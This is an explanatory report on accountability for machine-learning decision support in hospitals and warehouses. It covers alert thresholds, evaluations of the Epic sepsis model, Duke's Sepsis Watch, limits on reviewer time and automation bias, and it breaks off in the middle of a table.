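# Accountability for machine learning decision support in high-volume operations

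## How a recommendation becomes a decision, and who answers for it

Decision support is software that recommends an action and leaves a person to accept, change or reject it. Hospitals use it to identify patients whose condition may be worsening, health insurers to sort claims, warehouses to move staff between stations, retailers to order stock, and delivery platforms to assign work to drivers. Older systems followed rules that experts wrote. Machine learning replaces those rules with a statistical pattern extracted from past cases. Meyer (2024) points out in *Doing AI* that people often have to take the results on trust because they cannot follow how the software reached them.

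Such a system involves four parties. The developer builds or sells the model. The deployer, such as a hospital, insurer or warehouse company, uses it in its operations. The operator is the employee who receives the recommendation and acts on it, and an operator whose job is to check recommendations is called a reviewer. The affected person is the patient, claimant, worker or driver the decision is about. When a decision goes wrong, the developer can point to the warnings in the manual, the deployer to the operator who pressed "accept", and the operator to the software.

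### One patient and one warehouse worker

An invented hospital case shows where people make choices as a recommendation becomes a decision. A woman recovering from a hip operation has a fast pulse and a high white-cell count. The hospital uses a model to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. She takes steroids, which can raise the white-cell count without infection, but her family doctor's prescription for them never reached the hospital's records.

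The chain starts with data. The developer decided which past patients the model would learn from by choosing which hospitals and years to include and which odd-looking records to drop. Meyer writes that analysts make many such choices without working out how each one affects the result. He cites an experiment in which twenty-nine research groups used the same data to test whether football players with darker skin get more red cards. About two-thirds of the groups found a significant effect and the rest did not. The hospital's managers also decided which records to connect to the model, and did not pay for a link to family doctors.

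The model uses these data to compute a score, which is 0.62 for this patient. Scantamburlo, Charlesworth and Cristianini (2018) explain in *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences* that many models that sort cases into two classes work this way, first computing a number and then comparing it with a cut-off. The designers choose the inputs and the possible classes, while the learning procedure determines how the inputs affect the score. The score resembles a probability but need not be one, so a doctor who reads 0.62 as a 62 per cent chance of sepsis may be mistaken.

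The hospital's managers have set the cut-off, or threshold, at 0.60. At 0.65, the patient would not have triggered an alert. A lower threshold catches more true cases of sepsis but raises more false alarms. Test data can show how many of each to expect, but deciding how many needless courses of antibiotics are acceptable to avoid one missed case is a judgement about patients. A manager who leaves the developer's default in place has also made that judgement.

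Her score of 0.62 exceeds the threshold of 0.60, so the model flags her case for action. The on-screen alert recommends antibiotics within the hour. The developer wrote that text and the managers approved it. The wording "please review this patient" would have put less pressure on the reader.

The operator is a junior doctor who covers three wards that night because the managers drew up the rota that way. Scantamburlo and colleagues distinguish a model's output from the consequential decision, which a human usually makes after consulting the output. This distinction means little if the human has nothing to add, and according to Meyer, a person can contribute meaningfully only if they have information besides the recommendation. Here the doctor could get that information by asking the patient about her tablets. He could also override the alert, that is, depart from the recommendation. Instead,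 he prescribes without asking her.

Ten days later the patient has a severe bowel infection, a known complication of antibiotics. She complains, which is the last step in the chain. The hospital's complaints office has to work backwards through everyone's choices, using whatever records and powers the managers and the law have given it.

A warehouse case, also invented, follows the same steps. Every half hour a model scores each packing station for the risk that its parcels will miss the lorry. When a score is above the threshold, the software recommends moving named workers from the shelves to packing. It picks them by scanning speed, because the developer built the model on scanner data. One of them has a shoulder injury that only the personnel office knows about. The operations managers set the threshold low because a late lorry incurs a penalty and a needless transfer costs almost nothing.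 The shift supervisor has two minutes to decide and accepts the recommendation. The worker lifts heavy parcels all afternoon, hurts his shoulder again, misses the packing target and receives a warning. If he wants to contest the warning, the company's procedure sends him to the supervisor who approved the transfer.

### What accountability requires

The political scientist Mark Bovens, in *Two Concepts of Accountability*, distinguishes accountability as a virtue of officials and organisations from accountability as a mechanism through which somebody can call them to account. A company that advertises its "accountable AI" is claiming the virtue, which is the looser sense of the word, but the mechanism matters more to the patient and the warehouse worker.

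Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify his or her conduct to the forum, which can be a superior, a court, an inspectorate or a journalist. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens requires that possibility but not actual punishment. An ombudsman who cannot fine anyone but regularly secures redress therefore counts as a forum, while a press office that hands out information as it pleases does not.

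He wrote about European public bodies. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, apply the definition to machine learning and draw four questions from it: who is accountable, for what, to whom, and under which circumstances. The two cases differ in who holds the person accountable. The doctor can face a disciplinary tribunal of his profession, which will ask how far his own performance met professional standards. A shift supervisor has no such body above him. A court or a labour inspectorate may look into the warehouse, but the worker has to reach it first, and his only forum inside the company is a man with a stake in the outcome.

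Four related ideas are easy to confuse with accountability, and transparency is the closest. If the hospital published the sepsis model's error rates, outsiders would learn something useful, but no particular forum would have to examine the figures and nobody would have to defend them. Bovens therefore treats openness only as a precondition for accountability. Bagave, Westberg and colleagues (2025), in *Accountability Framework for Healthcare AI Systems*, take a similar view of software that explains a model's output. Explanations can help the parties justify their decisions to one another, but they are not enough on their own.

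Moral responsibility concerns blame, whether or not anyone asks for an account. *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) restates the standard view that people are morally responsible for an outcome if their acts or omissions helped to cause it and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. The person who is accountable can be different from the person who is to blame. Cooper and colleagues note that the accountable party may be someone who did not directly cause the harm, such as a corporate officer, chosen under the rules for their position in the hierarchy, their wealth or their ability to explain what happened.

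Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or to bear a penalty. Writers on computing frequently confuse responsibility with liability, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, and focusing narrowly on who must pay can obscure other questions of responsibility. The hospital's insurer might settle with the patient for a good sum on condition that both sides keep silent. Nobody would then have explained the threshold to her or to anyone else.

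Bovens also separates a fourth idea, consultation, from accountability, because accountability looks back at conduct. If the warehouse company had asked a panel of workers about the transfer software before buying it, the panel might have mentioned injuries, and the software might have been better. The company would still have to account afterwards for what it did with the advice.

### How responsibility gets lost

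In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson argued in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* that when many officials contribute to a decision in many ways, it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. He called this the problem of many hands. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum listed it as one of four barriers to accountability in computerised societies. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, have since applied the four barriers to machine learning. Even more people contribute there, because developers build on models and toolkits from other companies, and those models already had many makers.

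The patient's case fits this description. She would probably not have received the antibiotics if the managers had set the threshold at 0.65, if they had bought the link to family doctors, if the rota had put a second doctor on duty, or if the doctor had asked about tablets. So nearly everybody counts as a cause under the usual test, which is whether the harm would have happened without that person's act. Thompson instead asks which of these contributors fell short of what we may expect from someone in their position, and he is strict about excuses. A doctor cannot be excused because the next doctor would also have accepted the alert, since the same reasoning would excuse the next doctor and every doctor after that. Nor can managers plead that they did not foresee this patient's case. It is enough that they should have known that mistakes of this kind were probable, and a low threshold combined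 with one doctor for three wards makes hasty prescriptions probable.

Bovens lists four ways a forum can proceed when it is hard to tell who did what. It can hold the organisation itself to account, call the person at the top to answer for everyone, treat every member as answerable for the whole, or judge each person by their own contribution. He finds individual judgement the fairest and corporate accountability the most practical, because holding the organisation to account does not require the forum to establish who did what first. The problem of many hands is therefore more an obstacle to investigation than proof that nobody is responsible. Cooper and colleagues similarly regard tracing a harm from machine learning to its source as a technical problem that people can address.

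In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argues that no one can justly be held responsible for some of what learning machines do. In his view, a person can be responsible only if they know the relevant facts and can choose freely among alternatives based on them. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine transfers control to the operator through the operating manual, which specifies what the machine will do. The operator is then responsible for normal use and the manufacturer for defects. But a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory changes the rules by which it acts. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can then predict its behaviour, so neither has enough control to be responsible for it. One of his examples is a system that diagnoses lung cancer from biopsy images. Its programmer has made missed cancers very unlikely by accepting more false alarms, and Matthias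 thinks no one can justly be held responsible for a false alarm. He concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks is unrealistic, or accept this gap in responsibility.

The argument has some force in the hip patient's case. Nobody at the developer could have predicted that she would score 0.62, and if the model is a neural network, nobody can find the reason afterwards by inspecting it. The argument is strongest when the model keeps adjusting to the hospital's new data. It is weaker when the developer trained the model once and then froze it, because the model's rules are then fixed, even if obscure, and the hospital can test it on its own patients before relying on it.

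The main reply is that people chose to deploy the model and decided how to use it. They could not predict any individual score, but they could measure how often the alerts would be wrong. They chose the threshold, the wording of the alert and the number of doctors either in light of that figure or without measuring it. Matthias touches on this reply in his notes, where he allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling the machine without proper warnings, but calls that a different point. He also considers having a human expert verify each diagnosis, but sets the idea aside because the machine is meant for places where no expert is available. That objection does not apply to decision support, which by definition involves a person in the decision, though it has some force where cases far outnumber experts.

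Thompson generalises this reply. He writes about oil spills, bank failures and terrorist attacks rather than machine learning, and proposes to hold people responsible for the design of an organisation as well as for single outcomes. In his view, people who have the knowledge and power to change a harmful arrangement but leave it in place are responsible for the results. He would appoint overseers who are independent of the people they oversee and well informed about their work, so that everyone knows in advance whom to blame if nobody corrects a fault.

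The reply closes most of the gap for a sepsis alert or a staffing tool, but not all of it, because some failures may be ones that no careful deployer could have expected. Thompson also concedes that individuals' faults, even added together, often look small beside the harm. For example, a manager who chose 0.60 over 0.65 made a debatable judgement, and the patient nearly died.

A person whom an organisation keeps in an automated process can absorb the moral and legal blame for a failure and so protect the developer and the deployer. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls this a moral crumple zone, a term Meyer takes up, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision and protects the passengers. The hospital record shows only the doctor's name beside the prescription, and the warehouse supervisor approved the transfer, but neither of them chose the threshold, the data or the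 time available.

Meyer adds that operators are to blame either way if they follow a wrong recommendation without checking it or override a right one and cause a failure the software would have avoided. He also describes a measure of the operator's contribution, developed with a co-author, which is the share of the reduction in uncertainty about the outcome that is due to the person rather than the machine. By this measure, the operator's share falls quickly once the software does the task better than the operator, and it is zero for an operator who accepts every recommendation, even though the formal duty to decide has not changed.

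Nouis, Uren and Jariwala (2025), in *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making*, interviewed about forty people in a single NHS trust in the English West Midlands, 28 of them clinicians and the rest developers and administrators. The clinicians felt ultimately liable for patient outcomes while also relying on the output of AI systems. Such interviews show what staff expect, but they cannot establish whom a hospital or a court would actually blame.

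Bagave and colleagues propose joint accountability as a protection against scapegoating. They argue that clinicians, developers and others should answer for a decision together because they depend on one another to make it. So far this is only a proposal. Thompson's work contains the objection that when everyone is responsible for a fault, no one is likely to do anything about it. His use of overseers is also meant to keep the doctor from being scapegoated, but it gives named people narrower and clearer duties. Evidence is needed to show which approach works better in a hospital or a warehouse, and the answer depends partly on how many decisions the place makes in a day.

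### What high volume changes

A hypothetical operation handles 10,000 cases a day. The model flags 1,000 of them, 100 wrongly. Ten reviewers, who could be nurses, claims staff or shift supervisors, check the flagged cases and each work a seven-hour day.

Ten reviewers working seven hours each have 10 × 7 × 60 = 4,200 minutes between them, or 4.2 minutes per flag if nobody takes a break, makes a telephone call or writes a note. Spread over all 10,000 cases, the same time would allow about 25 seconds each. Meyer gives the example of credit applications, where an algorithm can process thousands in an hour but a careful person needs several minutes for each, and asks how much slowness we should accept to have a human look at every one. The deployer in the invented operation has settled that question by hiring ten reviewers and showing them only the 1,000 flagged cases. Nobody looks at the other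 9,000, so the reviewers' daily work will never reveal any that should have been flagged.

Each reviewer sees a hundred flags a day, of which ten are wrong on average. A reviewer who accepted every flag would be right nine times out of ten, so the work does little to teach reviewers to question flags. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite contrary evidence, makes them even less likely to do so.

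A model can also repeat the same error across many patients. A doctor who misreads white-cell counts harms some of his own patients, but a missing link to family doctors can mislead the model about every patient on steroids prescribed elsewhere, always in the same direction, for as long as the link is missing. At 100 wrong flags a day, an operation that runs every day produces 36,500 a year.

The size of that number does not by itself make anyone answer for it, and here Cooper and colleagues revive another of Nissenbaum's barriers, the habit of treating software errors as a fact of nature. They imagine a skin-cancer detector with a promised accuracy of 94 per cent. As long as it is that accurate, the developer can call each wrong diagnosis expected. In the invented operation, the developer may have promised that nine flags in ten would be right, and all 36,500 people can then be told that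 the system is working as specified. That is true, but it leaves out that somebody found the specification acceptable and could explain why.

Some harms are invisible in any single case. Suppose the share of wrong flags rises gradually from 10 to 12 per cent. A reviewer who checks 100 flags a day now sees about twelve wrong ones instead of ten. If errors are independent, the daily count normally varies by about three either way (the square root of 100 × 0.1 × 0.9), so the reviewer will not notice the change. Over a week, the whole operation produces 840 wrong flags instead of 700, against a normal variation of about 25, so anyone who has recorded which flags turned out to be wrong can clearly see the increase.

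Or suppose that the total stays at 100 wrong flags a day, but 30 of them fall on a group that makes up 5 per cent of all cases. About 6 per cent of that group are then wrongly flagged, compared with about 0.7 per cent of everyone else, so their risk is roughly eight times as high. Each reviewer sees about three of these people a day and has no reason to connect them. Cooper and colleagues ask whether, in such a situation, an account is owed to the whole group that bore the higher risk or only to the members who were harmed. A complaints office that handles one complaint at a time is unlikely to reach that question. The deployer and the developer hold the pooled figures that would show the pattern, if anyone keeps them, and they are also the parties that would have to answer for it.

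## Alert thresholds in hospitals

When the managers of the invented hospital set the threshold at 0.60, they also settled how many other patients the model would flag that year, how many cases of sepsis it would pass over, and how many alerts the doctors would have to answer. Three measures describe that trade. Sensitivity is the share of ill patients whom the model flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the illness whom it leaves alone. Positive predictive value, or PPV, is the share of flagged patients who really are ill, and it is the figure a doctor looking at an alert most needs. PPV depends on the other two measures and on prevalence, the share of all patients who are ill:

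PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The numerator is the share of all patients who are both ill and flagged, and the denominator adds the share who are flagged but not ill.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, 100 of them with sepsis, and can run the same model at either of two thresholds.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
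|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 50% |
| Specificity | 80% | 95% |
| True alerts | 80 | 50 |
| False alerts | 180 | 45 |
| Missed patients | 20 | 50 |
| PPV | 31% | 53% |

If each alert takes ten minutes to check, staff will spend about 43 hours on the 260 alerts at the lower threshold and about 16 hours on the 95 at the higher one. The lower threshold finds 30 more ill patients but produces 135 more false alerts, or 4.5 for each extra patient found. It is the better choice if missing a case of sepsis is worse than 4.5 needless checks and any needless antibiotics that follow, and if the hospital has enough staff. Staff with time to check only 95 alerts will neglect many of the 260, including some true ones.

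### Who should choose, and who answers for the missed patients

No one group is well placed to set the alert threshold alone. The developer can show how sensitivity falls as specificity rises, but does not know how many nurses work at night. Doctors know the harm an unnecessary course of antibiotics can do, but alerts add to their workload, which gives them a reason to prefer fewer. Managers control the rota, but may be tempted to pick the threshold that fits the staff they already have. The argument for managers and clinicians deciding jointly, using the hospital's own figures and with a named person signing the decision, is that the threshold and the staffing level depend on each other.

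Responsibility for missed patients is harder to assign than responsibility for false alerts. The record identifies a doctor who acts on a false alert, but a missed patient triggers no alert for a doctor to accept or override. The doctor still owes that patient ordinary care and may well recognise the sepsis unaided. However, whoever chose the higher threshold could know in advance that the model would miss about 50 of every 100 cases. Under Thompson's standard, foreseeing that mistakes of a certain kind are probable is enough for responsibility, so that person is accountable for the number of missed patients and for whether the hospital had another way to find them.

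### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, an American electronic health records company, released a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Hospitals chose the score that would trigger an alert. In 2019 the journalist Amy Carpenter Aquino described a hospital where a pop-up appeared at a score of 6 in the emergency department and 8 for inpatients. By Epic's own figures, published in CAP Today's *Using predictive analytics to gauge sepsis risk* (2019), the positive predictive value was 16 per cent at a threshold of 4 and 50 per cent at a threshold of 40.

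In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and others at the University of Michigan published an independent test in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. They reviewed 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients there in 2018 and 2019, and found sepsis in 2,552 of the stays, or 7 per cent. The model flagged 18 per cent of all patients but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, according to *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*, a summary by NHLBI, the federal institute that supported the research. Its sensitivity was therefore 33 per cent. Its positive predictive value (PPV) was 12 per cent, so staff would have had to check about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

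The researchers also reported the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which does not depend on any threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. Based on this figure, the NHLBI summary described the model as "63% effective at detecting sepsis early", although it had caught only a third of the cases.

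Much of the gap came from different definitions of sepsis and its onset. Singh explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had used billing codes to identify cases, and hospitals bill differently. Epic had also dated the onset of sepsis from the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the federal health agencies and removed scores that came after a clinician had acted.

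Epic, the developer, attributed the false alarms to a choice by the deployer, replying that Michigan had set a low threshold, which would be expected to produce more of them, as Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports. Michigan's threshold of 6 was within the range Epic recommended, according to Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic's reply also doesn't address the missed cases. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms, but it could only have added to the 1,709 missed cases, and it would not have changed the AUROC.

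The timing of an alert also matters. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) describes a later study of 77,000 adults at the same institution. The first version of the model looked accurate when the researchers included scores from after tests or treatment for sepsis had begun, by which time clinicians already suspected it. An alert at that point adds to their work without giving them new information. When the researchers kept only the scores from before treatment, the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than chance. Other hospitals obtained better results, and *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in external tests of the first version.

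### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which each health system trains further on data from its own past patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, while more than a hundred organisations still used the old one. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 hospital stays and emergency visits at four American health systems. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients, and it did better at every site and every threshold.

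To compare the sites, the researchers looked up the score at which the model would catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases in each.

| Health system | Score that catches 60% of cases | Encounters with sepsis | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 4.1% | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 6.4% | 88% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 3.5% | 94% | 25% |
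| MetroHealth | 35 | 1.8% | 96% | 20% |

If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60 per cent of its cases, perhaps far fewer. A developer's default or a nearby hospital's threshold is therefore a poor substitute for a local test. The table also shows how prevalence affects PPV. MetroHealth had the highest specificity of the four but a lower PPV than Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common among its patients.

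These figures leave out some sepsis patients. Epic advises against relying on first-hour scores for patients who do not yet have a blood count, so the researchers excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without one. These patients made up 10 per cent of sepsis cases at Emory and 30 per cent at Michigan. If we count them as missed, a threshold that catches 60 per cent of the remaining cases at Michigan catches about 42 per cent of all sepsis cases there.

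Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the new version at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts for nearly six months in 2024. The software scored patients in 198,494 encounters. Clinicians did not see the scores, which made the test cleaner because they could not react to alerts. The AUROC was 0.89. At a threshold of 9, the model flagged 21.2 per cent of encounters, with a sensitivity of 82.4 per cent and a PPV of 11.4 per cent. At a threshold with 60 per cent sensitivity, the PPV was 20 per cent.

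The first setting flags about 42,000 encounters, or 250 a day across the nine hospitals, and misses about 1,000 cases of sepsis. The second flags about 17,500 encounters and misses about 2,300 cases. The lower threshold therefore finds about 1,300 more people with sepsis, with about 18 additional false alerts for each. The trade-off is the same as in the worked example, but this real hospital group gets many more false alerts per additional case found because sepsis is rarer.

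Dutta and colleagues arrived at a threshold of 9 with a standard statistical rule that gives a percentage point of sensitivity the same weight as a percentage point of specificity. This weighting implies a judgement about patients, although it looks neutral. Only 2.9 per cent of these encounters involved sepsis, so one point of sensitivity is about 58 people and one point of specificity is about 1,900. Using the rule therefore means counting a missed case as equal to 33 false alerts. That may be sensible, but a hospital that adopts the threshold should know that it is making this trade-off.

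The new version did better than the old on timing. Wong and colleagues found only a small fall in accuracy when they counted just the scores from before clinicians had ordered antibiotics, cultures or a lactate test, a blood test that doctors use when they suspect sepsis. Dutta and colleagues found no fall when they counted scores only up to blood cultures or antibiotics. But the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they stopped at the first lactate order, so some of the model's apparent ability to predict sepsis may still come from doctors' suspicions.

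Neither study measured whether the alerts helped patients. For that the best evidence comes from elsewhere.

### Systems with better reported results

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS). *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes after implementation of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system for sepsis* (Adams, Henry and colleagues, 2022) examined its use at five hospitals, where it monitored 590,736 patients. The main analysis covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, the risk of dying in hospital was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody did.

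That is a large difference, but the researchers did not randomly assign which alerts would get a quick answer. Clinicians may confirm an alert quickly because the case is obvious or the ward is quiet, and those patients might have done better anyway. Statistical adjustment removes only the differences that were recorded. The comparison also includes only patients with alerts, so it cannot show how many would have died without the system.

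Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system, runs a programme called Advance Alert Monitor, which uses a model to predict which ward patients are about to deteriorate, from sepsis or any other cause. Nurses working remotely review flagged patients' records and contact the hospital's rapid-response team if they see a reason to. The programme started at different times in 19 hospitals. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compared 15,487 hospitalisations in which a patient reached the alert threshold after the programme had started with 28,462 in which a patient reached it at a hospital that had not yet begun. The adjusted risk of death within 30 days of the alert was 16 per cent lower with the programme.

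This comparison includes patients whose alerts led to nothing, so easy cases are much less likely to explain the result. But the study was not a randomised trial, and hospitals that had started the programme may have improved in other ways at the same time. The programme also combined the model with paying nurses to read the records of sick patients, and the study can't show how much of the benefit came from each.

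The evidence on deaths is weaker for the Epic model. A 2023 hospital study found that the odds of dying from sepsis were 44 per cent lower after an alert based on the model's first version was introduced. Dutta and colleagues consider the study open to serious bias because it identified patients through billing codes. If staff became more aware of sepsis, they would have recorded more mild cases, and the death rate would have fallen even if treatment had not changed. *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults* (2026), a systematic review, calls for randomised or quasi-experimental studies of patient outcomes before hospitals use such systems routinely, and for open reporting of the thresholds.

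### Alert fatigue and Duke's division of labour

Staff who receive many false alerts start to dismiss true ones as well, a problem known as alert fatigue. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2020) describes severe alert fatigue at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina before the hospital built its own sepsis system. An earlier pop-up had appeared more than 100 times a day for certain high-risk patients, and staff cancelled 86 per cent of the notifications.

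More recently, Henry, Adams and colleagues (2022) found in *Factors driving provider adoption of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system* that clinicians evaluated 89 per cent of alerts and confirmed 38 per cent of those they evaluated. The 62 per cent that clinicians evaluated but did not confirm is high, though well below Duke's 86 per cent.

A high dismissal rate does not by itself prove alert fatigue. If only 12 per cent of alerts are correct (the PPV Michigan found in 2021), a doctor who made no mistakes would dismiss the other 88 per cent. A hospital can learn whether staff are dismissing the right alerts only by checking what happened to the patients afterwards.

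The number of alerts also depends on how often the software can issue alerts for the same patient. Epic's model produces a new score every 15 minutes. In the 2021 test, doctors who checked a patient only the first time the score reached 6 would have evaluated eight patients for each case of sepsis. If they had checked every time the score reached 6, to find sepsis that would occur within the next four hours, they would have needed 109 evaluations per case, Healthcare Innovation reports. For the second version, Wong and colleagues put the figure at 24 to 69. They suggest silencing further alerts on the same patient for eight hours after the first, which would cut the number of alerts substantially. The remaining alerts would be no more accurate, and someone has to decide that it is acceptable for a patient who gets worse in hour five to go without a new alert until the eight hours end.

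In Sepsis Watch, Duke's system for its emergency department, a nurse relays the software's alerts to a doctor. The model gives every adult patient a risk score each hour. Patients above 60 per cent appear in red on a tablet monitored by a nurse from the rapid-response team, and patients who already meet the criteria for sepsis appear in black. The nurse telephones the senior emergency physician about each of them. The nurse may not diagnose or treat sepsis independently. The physician decides, and the nurse must have that conversation before moving the patient to a list for treatment or a list of those screened and cleared. The nurse then tracks whether patients on the treatment list receive each recommended step.

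During the six-month pilot, an average of 14 patients a day met the criteria for sepsis and 7 were at high risk, according to the 2025 review *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*. These numbers were small enough for nurses to telephone physicians. The positive predictive value at the chosen threshold was only 20 per cent, no better than that of the Epic model at some hospitals. The nurses made the alerts more useful by adding information. Although nobody had designed this step, they began reading a patient's full record before calling because they expected questions from the physician.

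Duke was also unusually explicit about responsibilities. Clinicians and developers reviewed patient charts several times before setting the threshold. The innovation team that built the model remained responsible for maintaining it, under the motto "we built it, we own it". A governance committee met every month, with leaders from emergency nursing, emergency medicine, hospital medicine, information technology and the innovation team. It heard complaints from frontline staff, discussed individual cases in which diagnosis or treatment of sepsis had failed, and could change the workflow. The team talked openly about switching the system off if it brought no improvement, and set up a safety board that included senior clinical researchers and the chief nursing officer.

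In Bovens's terms, the physician had to explain a diagnosis and the developers had to explain the system, each to people who could act on the explanation. The committee was the weak point, because its members came largely from the departments that ran the project and no patient sat on it. The team also wrote the account of how well the arrangement worked. An independently funded anthropologist did carry out 27 interviews and more than 30 hours of observation, but the trial of the effect on patients was still under way when Sendak and colleagues wrote. Duke is therefore a detailed example of how to assign the work, but it does not show whether patients did better as a result. The Kaiser study is stronger evidence that nurse review of alerts can be associated with fewer deaths.

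### Why performance changes

A threshold that suited a hospital when managers chose it can stop suiting it even if nobody changes the software. One reason is that the patients change. With Oregon's sensitivity of 60 per cent and specificity of 88 per cent, a fall in the share of encounters with sepsis from 6.4 to 3 per cent would lower the PPV from about 26 to about 13 per cent. The nurse would then make about twice as many needless calls for each true case. Sensitivity and specificity can also shift. Wong and colleagues think the Epic model is better at detecting sepsis that patients already have on arrival than sepsis that starts in hospital, which is more complicated. The model might therefore perform worse if a hospital begins to take more transplant or cancer patients.

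Definitions and coding also determine which alerts count as correct. Dutta and colleagues applied three official definitions of sepsis to the same encounters and found 5,832, 3,881 or 2,366 cases. The PPV ranged from 11.4 per cent under the definition they had used to train the model to 5.9 per cent under another. If a hospital changes its definition or its billing practice, the reported performance can therefore rise or fall without any change in care. A developer and a deployer can also each choose the definition that supports their own case.

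Treatment is the most awkward cause, because alerts are meant to change it. Wong and colleagues counted a case as sepsis if the patient had signs of organ dysfunction and the staff had taken a culture and given at least two doses of antibiotics. An alert makes cultures and antibiotics more likely, so it can help create the evidence that it was right. If the doctor in the invented case had also ordered a blood culture, the hip patient would have met the suspected-infection part of the definition, regardless of the steroids. Conversely, if early antibiotics prevented organ failure, a correct alert would be counted as false.

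Wong and colleagues looked for the first of these effects and found that the recorded rate of sepsis did not change after the new version went live. This is somewhat reassuring, but all four sites had already been using alerts from the old version, so their doctors' habits may have shifted years before. Dutta and colleagues saw no decline in accuracy, but their study lasted less than six months and the clinicians never saw the scores, so the model could not influence treatment. Their result may not apply to a hospital that has acted on the alerts for several years.

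In a one-page "Model Facts" sheet for clinicians, the Duke team advised stopping use of Sepsis Watch if its performance deteriorated because of changes in the data or the patients. To follow that advice, a hospital needs someone who keeps measuring performance and has the authority to change the threshold or turn the system off.

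## What human review can catch at high volume

A hospital can learn how often its model is wrong through regular measurement, but someone still has to stop each wrong flag before it reaches a patient. The number of wrong flags reviewers can stop depends first on time. In the invented operation, the ten reviewers have an average of 4.2 minutes for each of the day's 1,000 flags, 100 of which are wrong. Suppose a full review takes 12 minutes because the reviewer has to open the record, look for facts the model did not have and reach an independent conclusion. The team can then fully review 350 flags, leaving 650 unread.

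Suppose also that a full review catches 80 per cent of wrong flags and a hurried one catches 20 per cent. The managers could spend the same 4,200 minutes in any of these ways:

| Use of the time | Wrong flags among those reviewed | Caught | Not caught, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried review of all 1,000 | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Full review of a random 350 | 35 | 28 | 72 |
| Full review of the 350 most doubtful | 70 | 56 | 44 |

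The bottom row assumes that someone can rank the flags from most to least doubtful accurately enough to put 70 of the 100 wrong ones in the top 350.

The order of the rows depends on the two detection rates, which are assumptions. Hurried review catches more errors than full review of a random 350 if its detection rate is above 28 per cent, or above 21 per cent if full review detects only 60 per cent. To catch more than the ranked review, it would need a rate above 56 per cent. Even if the ranking were much worse than assumed and put only 25 wrong flags in the top 350, fewer than chance would, full review would still catch 20 of them. A deployer can replace the assumptions with measured rates by seeding the queue with cases whose recommendations are known to be wrong.

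The table also leaves out the correct flags that reviewers reverse by mistake. If hurried reviewers wrongly reverse 3 per cent of the 900 correct flags, they introduce 27 errors while removing 20, and the operation would make fewer mistakes without review.

In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) writes the time limit on review as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs to review in a period, L is the time needed to review each one at the required depth, and C is the reviewers' total time. Once V × L exceeds C, reviewers must skip some outputs or read all of them less thoroughly. Naito presents this as a hypothesis that still needs calibrating, but cites supporting evidence from patent offices. After promotions that cut the hours allotted to each application, examiners search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less valid on average.

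The invented warehouse exceeds the same limit at a much lower volume. Suppose the shift supervisor receives five recommended transfers every half hour, and properly checking each one takes eight minutes, including a call to the personnel office and a conversation with the worker. He would then need 40 minutes for checks in every 30-minute period, before any other work.

### Automation bias

More time would help less than calculated if the recommendation itself changes what reviewers see. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, in which 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious it looks. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

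| Radiologists | Correct rating when the suggestion was right | Correct rating when it was wrong |
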